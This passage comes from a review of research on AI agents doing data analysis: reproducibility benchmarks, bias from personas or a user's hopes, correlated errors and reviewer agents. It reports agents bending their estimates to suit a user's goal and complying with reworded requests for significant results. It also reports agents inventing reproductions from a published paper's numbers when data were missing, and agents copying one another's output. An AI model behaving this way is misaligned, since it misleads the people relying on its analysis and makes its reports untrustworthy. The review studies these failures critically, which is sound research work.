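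The verdicts show that averaging over all the specifications hides selection, but selection can't be the whole explanation. In the persona experiment, even the averages for each round moved apart before any agent had chosen a result to report.

Differences between the models are a weaker explanation for the studies' differing results. The persona gap appeared with both an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and the other study found no clear effect in models from either company. Its models were newer, so newer models may be better at resisting a stated belief. But an experiment with simulated hospital data, discussed below, found that more capable models were often easier to sway.

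Researchers could separate the two explanations by running one model with and without the repeated rounds, and with and without the reminders. At the persona experiment's prices, 20 runs of each of the four combinations for each of the two personas would cost less than $300.

### What happens without a persona

Agents produce different analyses even when nobody tells them what to expect. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same financial data and hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in which measures they chose. This variation doesn't have to favour either side, but when several analyses are available, an expectation can influence which one an agent chooses.

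Most users don't assign their agent a political identity, but they often say what they hope to find. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, studied this with 640 runs on data from four published studies that had found no effect. According to the summary in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, neutral and directional wording produced only modest shifts in the estimates. The agents refused open requests for a significant result, but they complied with some other phrasings and then reported inflated estimates. An agent's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat the same data when the request is worded differently.

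Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found larger effects from a user's stated goal. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which took part in a merger, so they knew the right answer. Prices at the merged hospitals rose by about 7–10% in three departments and not at all in the other three. The increases took up to two years to build up, and by the end the average across all six departments was about 4.2%. A sound but simple analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger would find about 2%.

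Fourteen models received these data with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they don't. A second version of the data relabelled the hospitals as shops. The experiment produced 2,160 responses.

When the user wanted to show that prices did not rise, the strongest models' estimates moved towards zero. The shift was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate models when the request was neutral. Asking for evidence of an increase generally raised the strongest models' estimates. The results for the shop data were similar overall.

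Allen and Peterson describe this as a trade-off between intelligence and integrity. They suggest that a model needs to see several ways of analysing the data to find the best one, and that the same ability lets it find an analysis that suits the user. Their measure of how far a model gives way to pressure is

(N − P) / N,

where N is its average estimate under the neutral request and P is its average when the user wants no effect. A model that goes from 2% to 0.5% scores 0.75. They calculate this for each department and take the average.

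The formula may exaggerate the trade-off. In three of the six departments the true effect is zero, so an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a trivial change into a huge score. Less accurate models with larger neutral estimates avoid this problem. The overall estimates still show that several of the best models shifted substantially under pressure, but the link between accuracy and susceptibility to pressure is less certain.

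A stated goal had a large effect here but only a modest one in Asher and colleagues' experiment, possibly because hiding a real effect can be easier than inventing one. The price increases were gradual and limited to some departments, so an agent could miss them just by using a cruder method. An agent usually has to search to get a significant result from a study that found nothing. Allen and Peterson's combined score for methods and accuracy did fall under pressure, most of all when the user wanted no effect. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and data.

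### Whether to call it confirmation bias

The persona agents fit the usual description of confirmation bias at every step, from the search to the report. That description doesn't require sincere belief, and the reports were as one-sided as sincere belief would have made them.

The main objection is that the agents were playing a role. Their instructions told them to approach the analysis as a scientist with strong political views. Some such scientists do analyse data selectively, and a model that imitates them well will do the same. The persona experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude Code favours one side of the immigration debate when nobody asks it to.

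But the instructions also asked for a rigorous analysis, and a rigorous scientist would try to keep strong views out of the results. The agents could have followed both instructions by, for example, testing the same objections whether or not the first estimate supported their assigned views, but they mostly behaved like partisans. "Role-following" describes the cause more accurately than "confirmation bias", although the damage to the analysis is the same.

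Allen and Peterson propose the term "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy" for the hospital experiment. The term is clumsy but more accurate than "confirmation bias", because the request expressed a goal and gave the model no belief to confirm. Claude Code's verdicts when it was instructed to select supporting results are probably best described as plain obedience.

The names matter because the causes have different remedies. If an agent is following a role, the developer can remove the role, and if it is trying to please the user, the user can keep their hopes out of the request. Neither would help if the agent formed its own expectation, for instance from the hypothesis or its first result, and then favoured it. That would be confirmation bias in the ordinary sense, and these experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

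A neutral persona could help fill this gap. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* included one for the immigration question, with 20 runs, but used it to map the range of possible results. The paper's main comparison is between the two opposing personas, so it doesn't show how far either moved the agents from their normal behaviour.

In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs, the agents found no support for the hypothesis in 35 of 40 verdicts. Most of the human teams reached the same conclusion, as did the earlier study mentioned in the instructions. The agents may have reached the right answer, or the mention of the earlier study may have influenced them. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in these data, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this with simulated data like Allen and Peterson's by varying what they tell the agents about earlier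 findings.

Removing the persona and the user's hopes from a multi-agent pipeline may still leave an expectation in the developers' instructions, such as S-Researcher's instruction to emphasise causal mechanisms. A planner can also pass a hypothesis to every agent that works from its plan.

Allen and Peterson recommend that users check for this kind of influence by analysing the same data under requests to confirm the hypothesis, to disprove it, and simply to test it. The school could ask one agent to show that the reading app works, another to show that it doesn't, and a third to find out whether it does. It would need to run each request several times, because agents with identical instructions also disagree. If the estimates still vary with the wording, the school shouldn't rely on any single run, including a neutral one.

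## How reliable complete AI analyses are

A complete analysis can succeed in three ways: its code runs, its result matches a trusted number, or its conclusion follows from the data. Any one of these is weak evidence of the others. For example, a second analyst who reran the school's script would get the same p-value of 0.029 even if the test was wrong for the way the school drew lots.

The number of decisions left to the agents largely determines what a study can measure. If agents receive the original code, they only have to run it, and researchers can check the output against the published results. Agents given only a dataset and a goal must make every analysis choice themselves, and researchers may have no trusted number to compare their results with.

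### Running someone else's code

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) sampled 384 quantitative papers from three leading political science journals and tried to reproduce their results from the original data and code. In their system, Claude decides what to do next and interprets error messages, while fixed programs do all the calculations. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched to the last printed decimal.

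The system could not reproduce 109 papers because they had no files to download, and another 24 because their data were restricted. It fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 (94.4%), including ten whose code it had to repair. Unavailable materials therefore account for 133 of the 147 failures.

This is an excellent result for running code, but Xu and Yang compared only the coefficients, because papers report standard errors inconsistently. In an ordinary regression, ignoring clusters changes the standard error but not the coefficient. A paper could therefore make that mistake, report a false finding and still count as fully reproducible.

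Reproducing a study's estimates exactly doesn't test the assumptions behind them. In one example, the system exactly reproduced all eight main estimates of how the size of polling stations affects vote buying in Colombia. These estimates rely on the maximum size set by the election authorities, and they are valid only if that limit affects vote buying solely through the actual size of the stations. Xu and Yang note that the data can't directly test this kind of assumption when a study has only one such source of variation.

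In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom to run and repair the code. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers. The team first ran the code by hand three times and kept only results that were the same each time. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks, often because of a missing software package or a file path that worked only on the original computer.

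The benchmark also includes ten tasks that are impossible because necessary data or code is missing. The right answer is to say so. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the code and data. The researchers then gave the agents the published paper as well. In a further experiment, they also asked the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

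| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| The same, with a request to match the paper | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

When the agents got impossible tasks wrong, they filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. Claude Code scored 100% on these tasks without the paper, 63.3% with it, and 70% with both the paper and a confirmatory request. Access to the published answers therefore seems to have lowered its score, although Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to the request. The request does appear to have affected Codex, whose score fell from 90% to 60%. These percentages are rough because there were only ten impossible tasks, each run three times.

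The overall scores barely show the problem because impossible tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark. The request made Codex more persistent, and its share of unanswered tasks fell to 0.5%. Someone who looked only at the overall score would prefer this version, although it was the most likely to invent a reproduction.

### Writing the code from a description

Most published papers describe their methods but may leave out choices that the code contains. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tested whether agents could rebuild an analysis from such a description in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They chose 48 economics and political science papers that human reviewers had already reproduced. They gave the agents the data, a summary of the methods and blank results tables, and the agents had to write new code to fill in the tables.

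| Agent | Coefficients produced | Right sign, of those produced | Within 2%, of those produced | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 81% | 91.2% | 43% | 35 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 85% | 85.2% | 38% | 12 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 85% | 84.9% | 34% | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 80% | 78.0% | 21% | 8 minutes |

Guessing that every coefficient is positive would give the right sign 68% of the time. The percentages also leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce, sometimes because the data were missing. If those count as failures, the best agent got the right sign for about 74% of all coefficients.

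The same model did much better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Both are scaffolds, software that lets a model run code and read files. Kohler and colleagues attribute OpenCode's advantage largely to effort, since it used more than twice as many tokens and cost $7.54 per paper instead of $1.11.

For the three best agents, over 70% of the coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. This standard is lenient because the interval describes how much an estimate might change in a new sample. The agents had the original sample, so a faithful copy of the method should give the original number. Suppose the published effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.012. If an agent's estimate is only one standard error from zero, it can have the right sign and fall within the interval, but its p-value is 0.32.

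The most common cause of mismatches was a gap or error in the paper's description of its methods. In one dataset the code for Democrats was 200, but the paper didn't mention this, and Claude Code assumed it was 100. Mistakes like this don't make the analysis crash. The agents' own errors were the second most common cause. This breakdown is approximate because another LLM traced the mismatches to their causes.

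Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. Most tables got a similar grade each time, but about half of the individual coefficients differed statistically from one run to another, which a user who ran the agent only once would not see.

### A clinical analysis, stage by stage

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) shows where errors enter when the agent also has to write the plan. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They ran the agent 27 times across three versions of the software. In nine runs it only proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out an analysis plan based on a stated aim, and in nine it received a detailed plan. The researchers compared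 the results with the code and output of a published study.

All nine of the agent's plans named the right statistical methods, and the completed runs produced nearly identical estimates of how long eyes typically took to reach good vision.

The code was less reliable. In seven of the nine runs that used the agent's own plan, the agent analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 for the main outcome. The researchers traced at least six of these errors to code that used "more than" instead of "at least". The two best plans led to some of the worst code. One of these plans excluded the number of injections from the model, but the agent included it.

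When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, the agent got the number of eyes right in seven of the eight runs that finished. The plan also said to leave out the injection count and explained why, but the agent still included it in the model in most of these runs. In the reference analysis, eyes that started with five more letters of vision on the chart reached good vision at 1.43 times the rate. Four of the eight runs came close to this figure, and the other four produced figures between 1.22 and 1.26.

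One run mistakenly split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised the model's apparent accuracy at ranking patients from 0.749 to 0.867. The same run also reversed the direction of another effect, and the agent wrote a confident explanation of why better initial vision "paradoxically" led to a shorter period of good vision.

The text usually matched the agent's own output, so invented numbers were not the main problem. Clinical reviewers rated eight of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and found minor problems in seven and serious ones in two. In one of those two, the agent recommended a drug for an outcome on which the published study had found no difference.

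The published analysis had flaws too. It didn't allow for observations from the same patient being related, and several variables violated an assumption of the model. An agent that reproduced the figure of 1.43 would have passed the benchmark with a questionable analysis. None of the agent's original runs tested the violated assumption, but when the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

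This small study tested one agent on one dataset, which the researchers had already cleaned. Its most useful result is probably that a good plan is poor evidence of good code. This matters because readers are much more likely to check the plan than the code.

### Measuring known quantities in physics

Particle physics has unusually good reference values. Moreno and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in short prompts to measure quantities from old collider data. The agents chose the methods, wrote the code and reviewed one another's work, while a human decided when they could look at the full data. Of nine results with a published value, eight were within two standard errors of it. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard errors too low because the agents had not fully corrected for how the selection of events varied with energy.

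Some of the eight measurements agree with the published values mainly because the agents' uncertainties are large. One is the strength of a Higgs boson signal, where 1 is the predicted value and 0 means no signal. The agents got 1.20 ± 1.13, compared with a published 1.01 ± 0.41. Their result is close to the published one but only 1.06 standard errors from zero, so it could not have shown that the signal exists. Moreno and colleagues warn against reading it as a precise measurement.

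The agents' first result from the full data was 0.34 ± 1.20. It relied on an arbitrary assumption about the uncertainty of one background process, even though the agents had already measured that process directly. When they used the measurement instead, the result rose to 1.20. The change was probably an improvement, and the two results are compatible, but the agents made it after seeing a disappointing number. Nobody knows whether they would have found the mistake if the first result had been close to 1.

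The agents also wrote a faulty test of how well their model fitted the data, which made every fit look nearly perfect until they replaced it. More often, they correctly described a weakness in the report but did not fix it in the analysis. Moreno and colleagues call this "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" and consider it the most characteristic feature of the agents' work.

These were single runs. When the researchers repeated the Higgs analysis once with Claude Fable 5, the estimated signal was negative, although its uncertainty was also large. The agents also made what may be the first measurement of a particular pattern inside jets of particles from electron–positron collisions. No published value exists to compare it with, so Moreno and colleagues present it only as a candidate for others to check.

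### Systems that search for discoveries

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, chooses its own hypotheses. A user supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing data and reading papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run includes 166 separate data analysis sessions. The system then summarises its discoveries in three or four reports that link each statement to its source.

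The developers asked outside experts to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the original code or sources. The experts supported 79.4% overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis but only 57.9% of those that interpreted several results together. The percentages imply that the last group had 19 statements, 11 of them supported, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Still, the data analysis seems more reliable than the conclusions drawn from it, as with the agents' verdicts on immigration.

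A conclusion usually depends on more than one statement. If it depends on five data analysis results, and each independently has an 85.5% chance of being correct, all five will be correct about 46% of the time.

The check also can't detect selection. An expert who repeats an analysis and gets the same result will call the statement supported, even if Kosmos chose it because it was the most striking of 166. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) held three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology to a stricter standard by testing whether the genes Kosmos had picked did better than genes picked at random.

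Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. A rank correlation across only four cell lines could not have been significant at the 0.05 level, because there are 24 ways to order four items and even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

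A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer ranked patients better than about 98% of random gene sets, but the difference in risk it found was not unusually large.

The third hypothesis concerned two genes in breast cancer cells. One did no better than chance, but the other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the response to radiation. Only about 39 of 10,000 random genes (0.39%) did at least as well, and Nusrat and Nusrat count it as a well-supported discovery. However, their test assumes that Kosmos chose CDO1 without looking at the correlation. If Kosmos searched the same data for genes with strong correlations, it would find a gene in the top 0.39% even if the data were noise. They acknowledge that a proper test needs new data.

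### Papers written entirely by agents

The Social Catalyst Lab's APE project has agents write whole papers evaluating public policies, with no human guidance. The economist Scott Cunningham collected all 651 papers with Claude Code and sent them to OpenAI for analysis. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes his analysis, which examines whether the agents p-hack and what rhetoric they think human readers expect.

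Finished papers can provide only partial evidence of p-hacking. A common way to detect it is to look for an excess of p-values just below 0.05. Suppose there is no real effect and an agent runs up to five independent tests, stopping at the first significant one and otherwise reporting the last. Its reported p-values will be about 5.6 times as common just below 0.05 as just above. But if the agent always runs all five tests and reports the smallest p-value, p-values will be about equally common on either side of 0.05. Both agents produce false positives 23% of the time, but this method would detect only the first.

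Audits that compare papers with the underlying files can find more problems. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), the researchers assessed 135 papers written by nine agents. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. None of the 21 papers without integrity defects met all the criteria that scientists had set.

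*ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 papers in which every competing system produced some papers with broken links between claims and evidence. The problems included scores on the wrong scale and descriptions of methods the agents had never used. These findings call for some caution because the audit's designers were promoting their own system as the solution.

These problems are hard to see from the finished manuscript alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which audits of AI-written research were correct 53.7% of the time when they used only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when they also used the files from the work. Half of the cases were sound, so 53.7% is barely better than guessing.

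Better records seem to help. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. However, the ledger protects only against invented figures, as does the tracing of numbers in Meta's system.

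Open-ended research also requires agents to judge whether a result is worth reporting. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The researchers may have judged work on their own questions harshly, but they also knew the subject unusually well.

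### How far older scores still apply

Scores for running existing code go out of date quickly. In 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) reported a best score of 36.6% for judging whether social science papers could be reproduced. Less than a year later, Claude Code scored 93.4% on SocSci-Repro-Bench. The benchmarks differ, so these figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but low scores from 2024 or 2025 are weak evidence about whether a current agent can run a replication package.

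Some of the high scores are inflated. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on CORE-Bench's social science tasks when they could see the papers' titles and authors. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed this information, the scores fell to 88.9% for Claude Code and 76.5% for Codex. The agents may have found or inferred some of the published answers instead of computing them.

There is less evidence of rapid progress in consistency and judgement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency from run to run. The tests covered agents in general, not data analysis, and the models are now old.

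The newest models can better handle data that contradict their assumptions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents had to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable when the simulator was wrong. Agents in this test could run four more experiments of their own design, an option that data analysis agents usually lack.

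Most of the detailed results above come from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the best current models probably have lower error rates. Failures such as ignoring an explicit instruction to leave out a variable may well become rare. Better models will help less when the necessary information is missing. If neither the paper nor the data shows which code means "Democrat", an agent can only guess or ask.

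## Whether agreement between agents counts as evidence

A user who doubts one agent's result can have nine more agents repeat the analysis. Ten matching answers may all contain the same mistake, even though they look much more convincing than one.

Agents that run on the same model have the same training, so they tend to make the same choices and miss the same problems. In the study of eye patients, most runs made the same coding error, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong number of eyes.

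The agents usually share the data too. Suppose the school's reading app does nothing, but random assignment happened to put the four best readers in the app group. Every agent that runs the right test will get the same p-value of 0.029. Their agreement is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but it adds nothing to the evidence that the app works.

### The effective number of judgements

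Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance by n. Correlated errors cancel out less, so the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)r, multiplies that variance, as it does for pupils in the same class. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of independent judgements:

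n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between agents is 0.5, ten agents count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents, and 150 count as about 2. Adding agents can never raise the effective number above 1/r. Reducing the correlation helps much more, since ten agents with r = 0.1 count as 5.3.

Measuring r, the correlation between the agents' errors, requires many tasks with known answers, to see whether the agents fail on the same ones. A single question is not enough, because ten identical answers may all be right or all be wrong. The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, and it describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

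P-Bench offers some evidence on data analysis. GPT-5.4 failed the Strict rule on all three attempts at 60.8% of the hard tasks. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened on about 34% of them. The gap exists partly because some tasks are harder than others. Three failed attempts can also produce three different p-values, which would at least warn the user.

A model can also repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data in which GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate, so greater consistency didn't mean greater accuracy. Current models would get far more of these questions right.

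### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

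Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But the nine models did no better on a separate test with definite answers, where together they were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on the sentence tasks.

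Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than between other pairs (0.39). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or a base model, and that more accurate models also had more correlated errors. If that is still true, newer models will make fewer errors but will share a larger proportion of them.

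For two agents, the probability that both accept a false finding is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each accepts it. If each accepts 10% of false findings, both will accept 1% of them when their errors are independent and 5.5% when r = 0.5.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They inferred 15 models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different inference method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reducing the correlation by 0.1 lowers the share by only about one percentage point here, and a slightly less accurate second model can cancel out that reduction.

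Agents in a pipeline can also pass errors on. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of the second agent's failures probably came from the faulty work it received. Using a different model for one agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from another company did not weaken it further.

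### 150 agents on one dataset

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a pilot study of agreement in a full data analysis. The researchers gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed over time. Each worked in an isolated environment because agents in trial runs without isolation had found and copied one another's output.

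The agents disagreed mainly because they made different choices at a few steps of the analysis. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both can be right if the average share price rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice, it spanned at most 0.25 points.

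The number of agents on each side reflects the models more than the market. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares, but when Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, 34 did. Someone who used only Codex would see almost complete agreement on a question with two defensible answers.

Agents running different models from the same company also tended to choose different measures. One hypothesis concerned market efficiency, which here means how closely prices follow an unpredictable random walk. To measure it, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows whether one price change helps predict the next. All 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over short and long periods.

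Two other agents then reviewed each report, and the agent that wrote it revised it. The revisions were often substantial, with 42% of agents changing a measure, but the spread of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away. The reviews may still have been useful, because a review can improve an analysis without making it more like the others.

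Finally, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. Within the groups that converged on a measure, the spread fell by 80–99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, the measure used in the top reports.

The agents' behaviour on trading volume suggests that something other than better arguments in the top reports led them to switch. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for this exchange and attribute the convergence largely to imitation. Because so many agents switched in opposite directions, the overall spread fell on some hypotheses and rose on others.

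The ratings came from the same two models, so the top reports partly reflected those models' preferences. Showing some agents five randomly chosen reports would have helped determine whether they were responding to quality or copying whatever they saw.

### Agents and human teams

The pilot copied the design of *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), in which 164 teams of human researchers tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in European share index futures. The spread of estimates across teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

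In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same task 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model saw only a description of them and wrote code for the researchers to run on their own computers. It revised any code that crashed or gave incomplete results. The table shows the estimated changes in percent per year. The spread is the range of the middle half of the estimates.

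| What may have changed | Human median | AI median | Human spread | AI spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realised bid–ask spread (a trading cost) | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised bid–ask spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
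| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI estimates generally vary less than the human ones and, on the more complex questions, centre on different values. The reported estimates only partly support this. The AI spread was clearly narrower on three questions but wider on two, and the AI and human medians were never more than about one percentage point apart.

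The pattern is much clearer when Huang and colleagues replace each estimate with the result of the closest analysis from a fixed list of common choices. The AI spread is then narrower on all six questions. For market efficiency, the AI median becomes a rise of 3.5% a year, compared with a fall of 4.8% for the human teams. For market orders, the AI spread drops to zero, so the original variation must have come from something outside the list, possibly faults in code that the model wrote without seeing the data.

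The model's runs used a much narrower range of methods than the human teams did. On market efficiency, all 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend, which only 36% of the human teams did. Most teams averaged relative changes instead. About a third of the teams removed or capped outliers, but none of the runs did.

The human results aren't necessarily right. Some teams calculated relative changes from day to day and compounded them over a year, which Huang and colleagues show can make the estimated trend far too low. GPT-5.2 avoided this mistake because it never used relative changes.

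All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted trends as well. Gao and Xiao suspect that they encouraged this by asking the agents for an average change per year. But Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same project materials as the human teams, and most of those teams chose another method. Models from both companies therefore seem to fit trends by default, so the fact that 308 agents chose this method is weak evidence that it is the best one.

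Agents don't always try fewer methods than people. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 20 Claude Code runs produced 1,058 estimates, compared with 342 from 20 human teams. But Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. A typical pair of Claude Code and Codex analyses shared 55% of the choices made in either one, compared with 38% for Claude Code and a human team and 45% for Codex and a human team. Both agents also rarely included Eastern Europe, while a quarter of the human teams did.

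### When agreement is informative

Agreement between agents is good evidence against mistakes that different agents would make in different ways. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, the Claude and Codex agents both found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had narrowed by about 6.2% a year. The agents wrote their code separately, so a random coding error is unlikely to explain the match.

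Using different models gives some protection against shared tendencies. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. A second provider helps, but the correlations above suggest that its agreement shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. It would be better to test several models on simulated data with known effects, then choose accurate ones that fail on different tasks.

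Users can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues separately asked each model about a claim and its opposite. For the school, these could be "the app group scored higher" and "the app group did not score higher". If two models each label both claims true, they must share an error. But this check can't detect cases where both models label the false claim true and the true claim false.

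Agents also need separate access to the data. In S-Researcher, one agent pools the data and summarises them for the planner, so its mistakes can affect every later analysis. Using different models doesn't solve this problem. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that they can all fail together if they rely on the same faulty evidence, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds that agents on different models typically share a prompt template too. Each agent should therefore start from the raw records and prepare the data itself. If the records are wrong or the lots happened to favour one group, the school needs new data, and a second trial with different pupils would be more useful than another 150 analyses of the first.

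Agreement is also stronger evidence if the agents did not influence one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies both conformity and shared models as causes of false consensus. Agents that see one another's answers may move towards the apparent majority even when it is wrong. A pipeline can prevent this by stopping the agents from communicating until each has submitted an answer, and by saving those first answers even if the agents later revise them.

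When agents disagree, the report should explain why instead of adopting the majority's answer. Readers learn more from being told that trading volume rose in dollars but fell in shares than from being told only which measure most agents preferred.

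## What reviewer agents catch and miss

When more agents repeat an analysis, they tend to repeat its mistakes. A reviewer agent instead looks for faults in another agent's work. How well this works depends on what material the reviewer can access, which model it runs on and how its objections are handled.

A reviewer that sees only the report can check whether the stated method suits the question. If it also sees the code, it can check whether the analyst used that method. Only the full transcript, which records every command and its output, would show that the analyst ran 40 other analyses first.

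Some reviewers can reject an analysis permanently. Others, like the one in S-Researcher, return it to the analyst for another try. CrossAudit, the system that Dong (2026) tests in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, returns work up to three times by default.

| Reviewer | What it sees | Model | What happens to faulty work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel in Moreno and colleagues' physics system | Written results and figures from each phase | Same as the analyst | The analyst must revise it |
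| Auditor in Bertran and colleagues' experiment | Report and full transcript | Same as one of the four analyst models | The researchers exclude it |
| Reviewer in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* | Structured summary of the reported analysis | Different company from the analyst | The researchers exclude it |
| CrossAudit, tested by Dong | The files that the analyst saves | Different company from the analyst | The analyst revises it, up to three times |

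### A panel of physics reviewers

Moreno and colleagues modelled their panel on large physics collaborations, where several committees examine an analysis before publication. The panel has six reviewers, each with its own instructions.

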